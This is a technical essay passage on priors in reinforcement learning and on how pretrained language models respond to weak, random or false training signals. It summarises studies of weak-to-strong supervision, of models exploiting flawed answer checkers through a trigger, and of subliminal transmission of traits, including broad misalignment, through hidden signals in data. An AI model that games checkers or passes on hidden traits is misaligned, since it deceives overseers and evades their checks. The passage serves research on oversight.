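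The first test was a chain of five states. One action advances the learner and the other returns it to the start, but each has the opposite effect 20 per cent of the time. Advancing from the last state gives a reward of 10, and returning to the start gives 2. The best policy earns 3,677 in 1,000 steps. BOSS averaged 3,657 when its prior left only the single probability of a reversal unknown, and 3,003 when it had a separate, unrestricted prior for each state and action.

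Asmuth and colleagues then changed two of the states so that their actions worked almost the other way round. This made the assumption of a single slip probability false, and BOSS earned less reward when it used that assumption. To avoid such an assumption, they developed a cluster prior, which lets the learner work out which states behave alike. A state is more likely to join a large cluster than a small one, but can always start a new one. This prior did about as well on the original chain as knowing that there was only one cluster, and it did better on the altered chain than learning each state separately.

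They also tested the cluster prior on a 6 by 6 maze with pits, in which a move went sideways 20 per cent of the time. The effect of a move depends only on which sides of a cell have walls, so there are at most 16 kinds of cell. BOSS used about ten clusters and correctly grouped the cells that mattered most for the best route. One version of BOSS behaved almost optimally nearly from the start, while versions of R-max, which did not use the clusters, needed 50 to 250 runs.

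Part of this advantage came from knowing about connectivity. Asmuth and colleagues explain that the possible outcomes in their prior set a minimum number of steps from any cell to the goal, so BOSS could easily ignore longer paths once it had found one that worked. A robot could use the same kind of bound to work out how much it might gain by looking beyond a teacher's route. However, the test did not include a teacher, and because R-max received less information than BOSS, the comparison does not show how much each part of the prior contributed.

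The maze had only 36 cells, but drawing one environment from the cluster prior took about ten seconds. Drawing from a flat Dirichlet prior is trivial, but *Learning is planning* (2012) reports that drawing from the cluster prior takes a lot of computation because the learner must repeatedly reconsider which states belong together. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a later method, SMARTSAMPLER, that reduces computing time by deciding how many environments to draw.

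Sharing evidence can also spread a teacher's errors. If a robot mistakes one of the teacher's diagonal moves for its own and treats all open cells alike, it may expect to move diagonally everywhere. If it kept separate counts for each cell, the error would affect only one cell.

Factored models share evidence differently, by describing a state as several variables and specifying which of them affect one another. In the grid with 13 doors, a full transition table would need about 2.7 trillion counts. A factored model could assume that the robot's next position depends only on its current position, its action and whether one nearby door is open, and that each door's next state depends only on its current state and whether the robot is pressing its switch. It would then need about 7,200 counts for the position and 104 for the doors.

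This saving relies on the variables the designer leaves out. If opening one door closes another and the designer has omitted that connection, the factored model cannot represent it, however often a teacher demonstrates it. *CASSANDRA* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to help identify which variables affect which, but warns that language models are unreliable at checking what an action requires and what it changes. In such a system, whether a connection is omitted depends on the language model's knowledge as well as the designer's.

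### What a wrong prior costs

Because any prior for a large environment will probably be somewhat wrong, it helps to know how quickly a small error becomes expensive. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a limit for Thompson sampling. They compare two learners that differ only in their priors. One has the true distribution of environments, and the other has a distribution that differs from it by ε:

expected loss from the wrong prior ≤ 2 · H² · ε · B

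Here *H* is the number of rounds, and *B* is the largest possible difference between the average rewards of two actions. The distance ε, called total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors assign to the same event.

The number of rounds appears squared because an error has many chances to occur and can then affect everything that follows. The proof has three steps:

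1. New data can push the two learners' beliefs further apart, but averaged over the data that the environment is likely to produce, the distance between them never exceeds 2ε.
2. Each learner acts on a single draw from its beliefs. The average difference between their choices in any round is therefore at most 2ε, and the difference between their whole histories is at most 2Hε.
3. One different choice can change everything afterwards. In the worst case, the learner loses *B* in all *H* rounds, so the expected loss is at most 2Hε × H·B.

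With ε = 0.01 and *B* = 1, the limit is 2 after ten rounds, when the largest possible loss is 10. After 50 rounds, both are 50, so the limit is no longer useful. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors for which the loss is about H²·ε ÷ 2, so no general proof could remove the square. Their examples need many more actions than rounds and a very small ε, so typical losses may be much lower.

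The limit also applies to other learners whose choices change only gradually with their beliefs. If a learner uses *n* draws for each decision, the limit is *n* times as high. The limit does not apply to a learner that tries every action that its prior gives any chance of being best, because a tiny change to the prior could completely change what the learner does.

The result limits only the average loss over all the environments the learner might face, so a zero can still cause lasting harm in some of them. Suppose one building in 100 has a lift that would save a robot 0.3 per run, and the robot's prior is correct except that it leaves out the lift. Over 1,000 runs, the average loss across all buildings is at most about 3, but the loss in the building with the lift is close to 300, and no teacher there can reduce it.

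#### Learning a prior from earlier tasks

A learner could also estimate its prior from experience of similar tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues calculate how many earlier tasks this requires for one-step choice problems. If the actions have independent values and each reward is either 0 or 1, the number is proportional to:

A² · log(A ÷ δ) ÷ ε²

*A* is the number of actions, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. Halving the error in the prior takes four times as many earlier tasks. The loss limit grows with H², so keeping the same limit over twice as many rounds requires one-quarter of the error, which takes 16 times as many earlier tasks.

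If the actions' values are related, the learner must also estimate those relationships. In the version with normally distributed rewards, the number of earlier tasks it needs then grows with A⁴. In a simulation with six related actions and ten rounds per task, a learner that used 5,000 earlier tasks to estimate both the average values and their relationships performed about as well as one that knew the true prior. A learner that estimated only the averages did much worse, however many tasks it saw.

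Simchowitz and colleagues extend the loss limit to tasks with many steps and hidden states, but warn that estimating a prior for such tasks may be much harder. The earlier tasks must also resemble the new one. If one building in 1,000 has a lift, a robot that has learned from 500 buildings has a 61 per cent chance of never having seen one. Unless its method reserves some probability for moves it has not seen, its learned prior will give those moves zero probability, as a careless designer's prior might.

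### Stating a prior in words

People often know facts about an environment that are easy to say but hard to express as counts, such as "the lift goes only to the third floor". In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) let a designer state a prior in ordinary language. Three language models carry out posterior sampling. One turns the text into a specific hypothesis about the environment, another acts as if the hypothesis were true, and the third rewrites the text after each run to record what the learner has learned and what is still uncertain.

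This worked well when the uncertainty was easy to describe. In one task, the learner had eight attempts to open a lock that had 720 possible codes. In another, it had six attempts to guess a five-letter word. In both, it could keep track of possible codes or letters instead of every transition, and it explored more effectively than the other language-model agents.

In a customer service task, the language model GPT-4o wrote the learner's prior by listing possible causes of each customer's problem and estimating their probabilities. The list sometimes omitted the real cause, but the learner still did about as well as the other agents. It did clearly better than them once Arumugam and Griffiths made sure that the list included the real cause, though GPT-4o still estimated how likely that cause was.

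The learner had more trouble keeping track of random transitions. In RiverSwim, it could collect a tiny reward downstream or swim upstream to reach a large one, but each attempt to swim upstream succeeded only 35 per cent of the time. With three states, a learner based on GPT-4o lost almost as much reward per run at the end as at the start. A learner based on o1-mini did about as well as ordinary posterior sampling, but with four states and longer runs, it too failed to improve enough.

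Arumugam and Griffiths found several causes. The text described a Dirichlet prior, and the language model counted transitions correctly, but the model's hypotheses kept giving noticeable probability to transitions and rewards that did not exist. Raising the starting counts from 0.1 to 1 did not help significantly. Even when the hypothesis was accurate, the model often failed to plan far enough ahead. In some of the earlier GPT-4o runs, a transition that the learner had already discovered disappeared from the text, which could stop the learner from ever reaching the large reward. GPT-4o and o1-mini date from 2024, so newer models may handle more states, but the errors show that writing "Dirichlet" in a prompt does not guarantee correct updating.

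#### Writing the environment as a program

Recent methods avoid some of these errors by using a language model to write a program that represents the environment. Ordinary software can then do the updating and planning. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse et al., 2026) introduces Pinductor, a method of this kind for environments that the learner can only partly observe. The language model writes a program from a description of the task, the variables that make up a state, and ten demonstrations. Pinductor tests how well the program predicts what the demonstrator saw, and the language model then revises it.

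Testing and revision were essential. In a grid world with lava, the program from a single request succeeded in 8 per cent of runs, compared with 83 per cent for the full method. In a grid world with four rooms, the figures were 5 and 80 per cent. The full method needed only three further runs, and on most tasks it performed about as well as or better than a standard reinforcement learner that had the same demonstrations and 1,000 runs.

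Pinductor also has two ways to recover from an overconfident prior. It softens the program's predictions so that an unexpected observation has a low probability instead of zero. The language model can add a transition that an earlier version of the program left out, which a Bayesian learner with a fixed prior cannot do.

However, revision helps only if the data reveal the mistake. In a block-stacking task, Pinductor succeeded in 60 per cent of runs, while the same planner with the correct environment succeeded in 97 per cent. Six and colleagues traced the learned model's limitation to one rule about what the gripper does at the end of the row. The demonstrations did not determine this rule, and further practice did not reliably correct it. When they sent the language model the same request 50 times, it wrote a completely correct program only 36 per cent of the time.

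*World Models* (2026), a survey, explains that accurate predictions are not enough because several models can fit the same observations perfectly and still disagree about actions that nobody has tried. The prior then determines which model the learner uses. Six and colleagues hand-picked their ten demonstrations to cover informative parts of each task. A learner whose teacher always took the same detour would have to rely much more on the prior, but their experiments do not test this.

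The method may also work less well outside tasks with clearly defined symbols. Six and colleagues report poor preliminary results for CartPole, in which a moving cart must balance a pole. The language model sometimes wrote sensible equations of motion, but finding the right numbers for them was difficult.

General knowledge can mislead a learner when an environment breaks the usual rules. For example, a language model that has read many warnings about lava may avoid it even in a game whose stated rules make it safe to cross. *Code over Words* (2026) calls this problem "semantic inertia". Its remedy is to train a language model on pairs of identical-looking grids with contradictory rules, so that the model must write different transition programs for the same picture. A planner then uses the program to choose actions, and the language model rewrites the program whenever the rules change.

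A learner can also gather evidence about its environment before it tries to earn rewards. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) has a language model explore freely while predicting the next state, replaces its descriptions of states with accurate ones, and trains it on the result before reinforcement learning begins. This knowledge does not depend on a teacher's route, but it covers only the places the untrained model explored.

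## Pretrained language models with weak or false teachers

A pretrained language model has learned to predict text from a large collection of documents, so it already assigns much higher probability to some answers than to others before any further training. Developers fine-tune it with a teacher, which may be a set of labels, a reward or another model's output. The pretrained model acts as an implicit prior. It can limit how far a false teacher shifts the model's answers, and it may also contain skills that even a poor teacher can bring out. These two effects are easy to confuse because both can leave the model performing better than its teacher.

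### A penalty for leaving the starting point

If training only maximised a reward, the best policy would write nothing but the highest-scoring text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even if the reward matched people's preferences perfectly. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model:

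objective = expected reward − λ · KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the pretrained model and π is the model in training. KL(π, π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(x) ÷ π₀(x)] over the texts *x* that the model in training writes. The KL weight λ, which Korbak and colleagues call β, sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective is:

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x) ÷ λ) ÷ Z

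The reward for text *x* is r(x), and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This has the same form as Bayes's rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Substituting π* into the objective shows why it is the best policy:

objective = λ · log Z − λ · KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never below zero, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

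Suppose, with invented numbers, that a question has one right answer and one wrong one. The pretrained model gives the wrong answer with probability 0.1. A false teacher gives the wrong answer a reward of 1 and the right answer 0. With λ at 1, the wrong answer ends up with this probability:

0.1 × exp(1) ÷ [0.1 × exp(1) + 0.9] ≈ 0.23

With λ = 0.1, the same calculation gives more than 0.999. The table shows how the result changes if the wrong answer starts out less likely.

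| Pretrained probability of the wrong answer | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% | 99.96% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.001 | 0.3% | 96% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.000001 | Under 0.001% | 2% | 99.8% |

A better prior lowers the λ needed to keep the right answer ahead, but by less than one might expect. In the first row, λ must be above about 0.46. In the last row, where the wrong answer starts out 100,000 times less likely, λ must still be above about 0.07.

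The penalty also limits how much the model learns from good teachers. If the answer with probability 0.1 were correct and earned a reward of 1, its probability too would rise to only 0.23 with λ at 1. A low λ means trusting the reward more, much as a high β means trusting a demonstrator more. The developer usually decides in advance how much to trust the teacher instead of estimating the teacher's competence.

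This prior has an advantage over Syed and Schapire's, which enough demonstrations could overwhelm: longer training on the same reward brings the model closer to π* without changing π*. However, Korbak and colleagues describe their account as preliminary. It offers little guidance on choosing λ, and a neural network may not be able to represent π* exactly.

### Likely answers and possible moves

The pretrained model's probabilities are a prior over outputs, not a connectivity prior. Transitions in text generation are trivial, because adding a word to a text always produces the extended text. The uncertainty is about which text is worth writing. In this respect, the pretrained model resembles Syed and Schapire's prior over policies more than Price and Boutilier's map of a grid.

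Suppose a language model gives instructions to a robot in a tall building that has no lift. The model may still give "take the lift" a high probability, because most tall buildings have lifts. A false reward for that instruction would make it even more likely, and the KL penalty would not test whether the lift exists. The model may encode facts about the building that a designer could turn into a prior over transitions, but the penalty compares only the probabilities of outputs.

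Pretraining also rarely produces the zero probabilities that gave connectivity priors much of their effect. A language model normally gives every possible next word some probability, however small, so a large enough reward can make almost any output likely. Korbak and colleagues describe how a developer can give certain texts, such as those with swear words, zero probability by defining a target distribution that excludes them and keeps the pretrained model's relative probabilities for the rest.

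### Strong students with weak teachers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a strong model could learn from a weaker one without inheriting its mistakes. They wanted to know how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves, and used small models in place of the people.

They first fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on those imperfect labels. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do with a good teacher. They summarised the results with this measure:

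performance gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the model trained on correct labels 90, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and that model. If the student had also scored 60, it would have recovered none of the gap.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the computing power used to pretrain them varied by a factor of about ten million. The tests covered 22 language datasets, chess puzzles and reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot replies people will prefer.

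Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but by very different margins. On the language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but sometimes more than 40 per cent when teacher and student were close in size. In reward modelling, they usually recovered about 10 per cent and almost never more than 20. The reward modelling result is discouraging because developers use reward models to train chatbots.

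Burns and colleagues improved some of these results by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when these contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on the language datasets from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. It slightly reduced performance when the student was not much larger than the teacher. For chess, using a chain of progressively larger models worked better than one large jump in size, but the same approach did little for the language datasets and nothing for reward modelling.

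The student's starting knowledge protected it only temporarily. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student trained only to fit the teacher's labels should eventually copy everything the teacher does, including its mistakes. Students much larger than their teachers often improved at first, then got worse before they had seen all the training data once. On the language datasets, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap, but finding that moment required correct labels.

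Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did. This fits the idea that a better prior gives more protection, but the larger students also had more existing ability to recover. The measure cannot separate the two effects because it uses the weak teacher as its baseline. A student could score well above its teacher and still do worse than it would have with no teacher. The large models could already do many of the language tasks after seeing five correctly labelled examples in a prompt, and they did worse when the labels came from a weak model.

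Burns and colleagues also warn that their students' skills may have been unusually easy to bring out because the pretraining data contained human-level work on similar tasks. Weak models' errors may also be harder to imitate than people's errors.

Later theory supports the warning about training for too long. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on a student's error in classification tasks. The weak teacher's quality and the training objective are the main limits on the student, so the teacher must be fairly accurate and well calibrated. For tasks with numerical outputs, the paper proves that under certain assumptions a student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. Without such assumptions, disagreement would not guarantee improvement, since the student could be the one that is wrong.

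### Random rewards and rising scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that some models improved even when the reward, unlike a weak teacher, gave no useful information. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a program normally awards 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. They kept the training questions but replaced the reward.

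The table shows the change in accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The model scored 49.4 per cent before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model commonly gave | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

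The same rewards rarely helped other families of models. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse with false rewards. On AIME 2025, a competition whose questions appeared after the models' training data ended, correct rewards worked clearly better than the others even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The other rewards changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

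Under the Bayesian formula, random rewards should not improve the model. If every answer has the same expected reward, exp(r ÷ λ) is the same for all of them and cancels out, so π* is the pretrained model. Any systematic improvement must therefore come from how the training algorithm works or how the researchers measured performance.

#### A habit worth amplifying

Shao and colleagues suggest that training strengthened Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code when answering. Before training, the model wrote code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. With false rewards, the share rose to around 90 per cent or more. The next table gives the accuracy of four models before training, with and without code.

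| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65% | 61% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 54% | 53% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 40% | 62% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98% | 21% | 40% |

The paper gives the first model's accuracy without code as 28 per cent in the text and 35 per cent in a table, but only 28 is consistent with the overall score of 49.4.

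Using code helped the first two models but was associated with worse results in the other two. Shao and colleagues tested this by making each model begin its answer with a statement that it would use Python. Without any training, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 49 to 64 per cent, while that of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 42 to 22 per cent. OLMo2-7B-SFT usually got worse when it was rewarded for format alone, but gained 8.9 points when the reward also required it to avoid Python. A training signal that amplifies a model's existing habits is therefore useful only if those habits are good.

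Python use explains only some of the gains from false rewards. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from answers that used Python, the gain from the format reward disappeared, but the MATH-500 gain from rewarding wrong answers persisted. They suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so earning the reward still required mostly sound reasoning. The model is also unusually sensitive to the wording of prompts. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the model's MATH-500 result by 19.4 per cent over the default prompt.

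#### How noise could favour the prior

Shao and colleagues trained the model with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. An answer becomes more likely if its reward is above the average and less likely if it is below. When rewards are random, a right answer's reward is as likely to be below the average as above it, so the comparison gives right answers no advantage over wrong ones.

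The proposed explanation is clipping, which limits how much the algorithm can change a word's probability in one round. With a typical limit of 20 per cent, a word with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping takes effect. Above 0.6, further rewards for the word have no effect but penalties still lower its probability, so random rewards push it back down on average. Below 0.4, the reverse happens and random rewards push it back up.

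A word with a probability of 0.85 cannot reach the upper limit, because its probability would have to exceed 1.02. So it never gets the downward push, but it can still get the upward one. Over many rounds, noise could make the model's most likely words even more likely. If those words usually lead to correct answers, accuracy rises.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance within 650 training steps. Some of these runs still improved a good deal and others got worse, so the researchers did not draw a conclusion about the exact mechanism.

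### Remembered answers

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that training mainly helped the model to retrieve answers it had memorised. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and gave the right final answer in 53.6 per cent. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. Qwen's figures fell to 0 and 2 per cent on a benchmark released after the model.

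They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. Inverting the reward, so that worse answers received higher rewards, made performance collapse quickly.

The memorisation is well established, but the new problems differed from MATH-500 in other ways besides being unfamiliar to the model. They were long calculations with awkward decimals, and Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for close answers instead of a 1 or 0. Writing code without running it may also help less with such calculations than with ordinary mathematics problems. The experiment shows that the gains don't carry over to this task, but not that all the gains on MATH-500 came from memory.

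*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers inside the network that it links to a switch from reasoning to memorisation. However, it treats questions the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, so it partly assumes the contamination it sets out to explain.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both the clipping and contamination explanations. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of the words, and they calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it, roughly the opposite of Shao and colleagues' result. Both teams saw large differences between runs, so chance may account for part of the disagreement.

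Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen-Math family. A Llama model that had already learned from a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 in 100 steps of training with random rewards and no clipping, but its training then collapsed. With clipping, it improved without collapsing. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less, even though it too may have seen the test problems. They conclude that only strong models benefit from random rewards.

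These results show that the effect occurs in more than one model family and that contamination alone is not enough to produce it. Contamination may still contribute, because Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the Llama base model and its teacher showed signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

Their mathematical explanation also has a gap. They calculate how much of the signal in favour of correct answers is lost when the rewards are random:

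average loss = (number of right answers × number of wrong answers) ÷ size of the group

In a group of 16 with 12 right answers, the loss is 3, which by the paper's definition equals the whole signal from correct rewards, so on average nothing remains to favour the right answers. The formula can help explain why training is more stable when most answers are right, but not why accuracy should rise.

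Shao and colleagues first left the mechanism to future work, but in a February 2026 revision they attributed the effect to clipping, which amplifies behaviour that was already likely. They also acknowledged that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in ability. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several families of models and including false rewards as a control. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, still describes the cause as an open question because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

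### Recovering a skill or resisting a teacher

On any of these accounts, the gains came largely from something the model had before training, whether a way of reasoning, a memorised answer or a tendency to be right. Recovering existing abilities in this way is different from protection, where the prior keeps a teacher from making the model worse. Random rewards are a poor test of protection because they add noise but don't consistently reinforce any particular mistake.

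Inverted rewards are a better test, because they favour wrong answers every time. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed under them despite having the same pretrained knowledge as in the other experiments. Rewarding commonly given wrong answers raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 24.1 points, but this may not mean that prior knowledge protected it, because MATH-500 contains different questions from the training set. The model could have learned the wrong answers to the training questions while also improving its general method.

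The experiments on random rewards also show little about the KL penalty, because Chen and colleagues set its weight to zero, following the settings of Shao and colleagues. The pretrained model still mattered because training began with its weights and rewarded only answers the model itself produced. To measure how much the penalty protects a model, researchers would have to repeat the training with the same false reward and several values of λ, then compare each result with the model before training. They would also need a test the model could not have memorised.

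There is some evidence that a prior can protect a model by keeping it from finding a flaw in the reward. Some automatic checkers wrongly accept any answer that contains a certain trigger, which a model can learn to exploit. *Checking the Checkers* cites work in which a model too weak to produce the trigger could not exploit the checker, and other work in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted such exploits even after researchers had primed it for them, unlike Qwen models of similar size. However, the prior also makes a model equally unlikely to discover a good answer that it almost never writes.

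### Traits hidden in numbers

Pretraining can also make a student more vulnerable to its teacher. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a student on these sequences, and the student came to prefer owls too. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, also covers broadly misaligned teachers. Filtering the data may not help, because the signal is not in the meaning of the text.

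The effect appeared only when the teacher and student had the same base model. This rules out the explanation that the numbers contained a coded reference to owls that any model could read, because a student with a different base model should then have picked it up as well.

Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem about a teacher and student that start with the same weights, the adjustable numbers inside a network. If the teacher takes a small training step towards some trait, and the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, the student's step cannot point away from the teacher's, whatever inputs the student trains on.

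An invented model with two weights, *u* and *v*, shows why. Its preference for owls is *u*, and its preference for the digit 7 is *u* + *v*. Both weights start at zero in the teacher and the student. Fine-tuning the teacher to like owls raises its *u* to 1, which also raises its preference for 7 to 1. The student is trained only on the teacher's numbers, so it learns to match the preference for 7. Ordinary training changes both weights equally, so each ends at 0.5, which gives the student half the teacher's preference for owls.

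Now suppose a student has a different base model, in which the preference for 7 is *v* − *u*. Training it to match the same numbers raises *v* to 0.5 and lowers *u* to −0.5, so its preference for owls falls. A student therefore picks up the teacher's change from these numbers only if its weights work in the same way as the teacher's.

The general argument has the same structure. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be a table showing how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs change by about JΔ. If the student minimises the squared difference from those outputs, its first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To compare the directions of the two changes, we multiply them together weight by weight and add up the results:

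Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The result is a square, so it cannot be negative, which means the student does not move away from the teacher. If the student starts with different weights, it has a different table J, and the result can have either sign.

The theorem covers small steps and does not show how strong the transferred trait will be, so a student could move in the teacher's direction without acquiring a noticeable preference. Cloud and colleagues therefore tested the idea on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The student trained only on images of random noise, learning to match some extra outputs of the teacher that had nothing to do with digits. It still identified more than half of the digits correctly, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing, but only if it had started with the same weights as the teacher.

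It is less certain how widely the effect occurs in language models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while other researchers found it in one of Google's Gemma models. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the paper concentrates on models with public weights, and its explanation is hard to check for the GPT models.

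A KL penalty might not stop this kind of transfer. If developers measured the penalty only on number sequences, it would limit changes in the student's numbers but not directly limit what the student wrote about animals. Giving the student a different base model from the teacher's would address the hidden signal more directly, but it would not remove mistakes visible in the data. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the students still copied some of their teachers' wrong labels even though they were different models.
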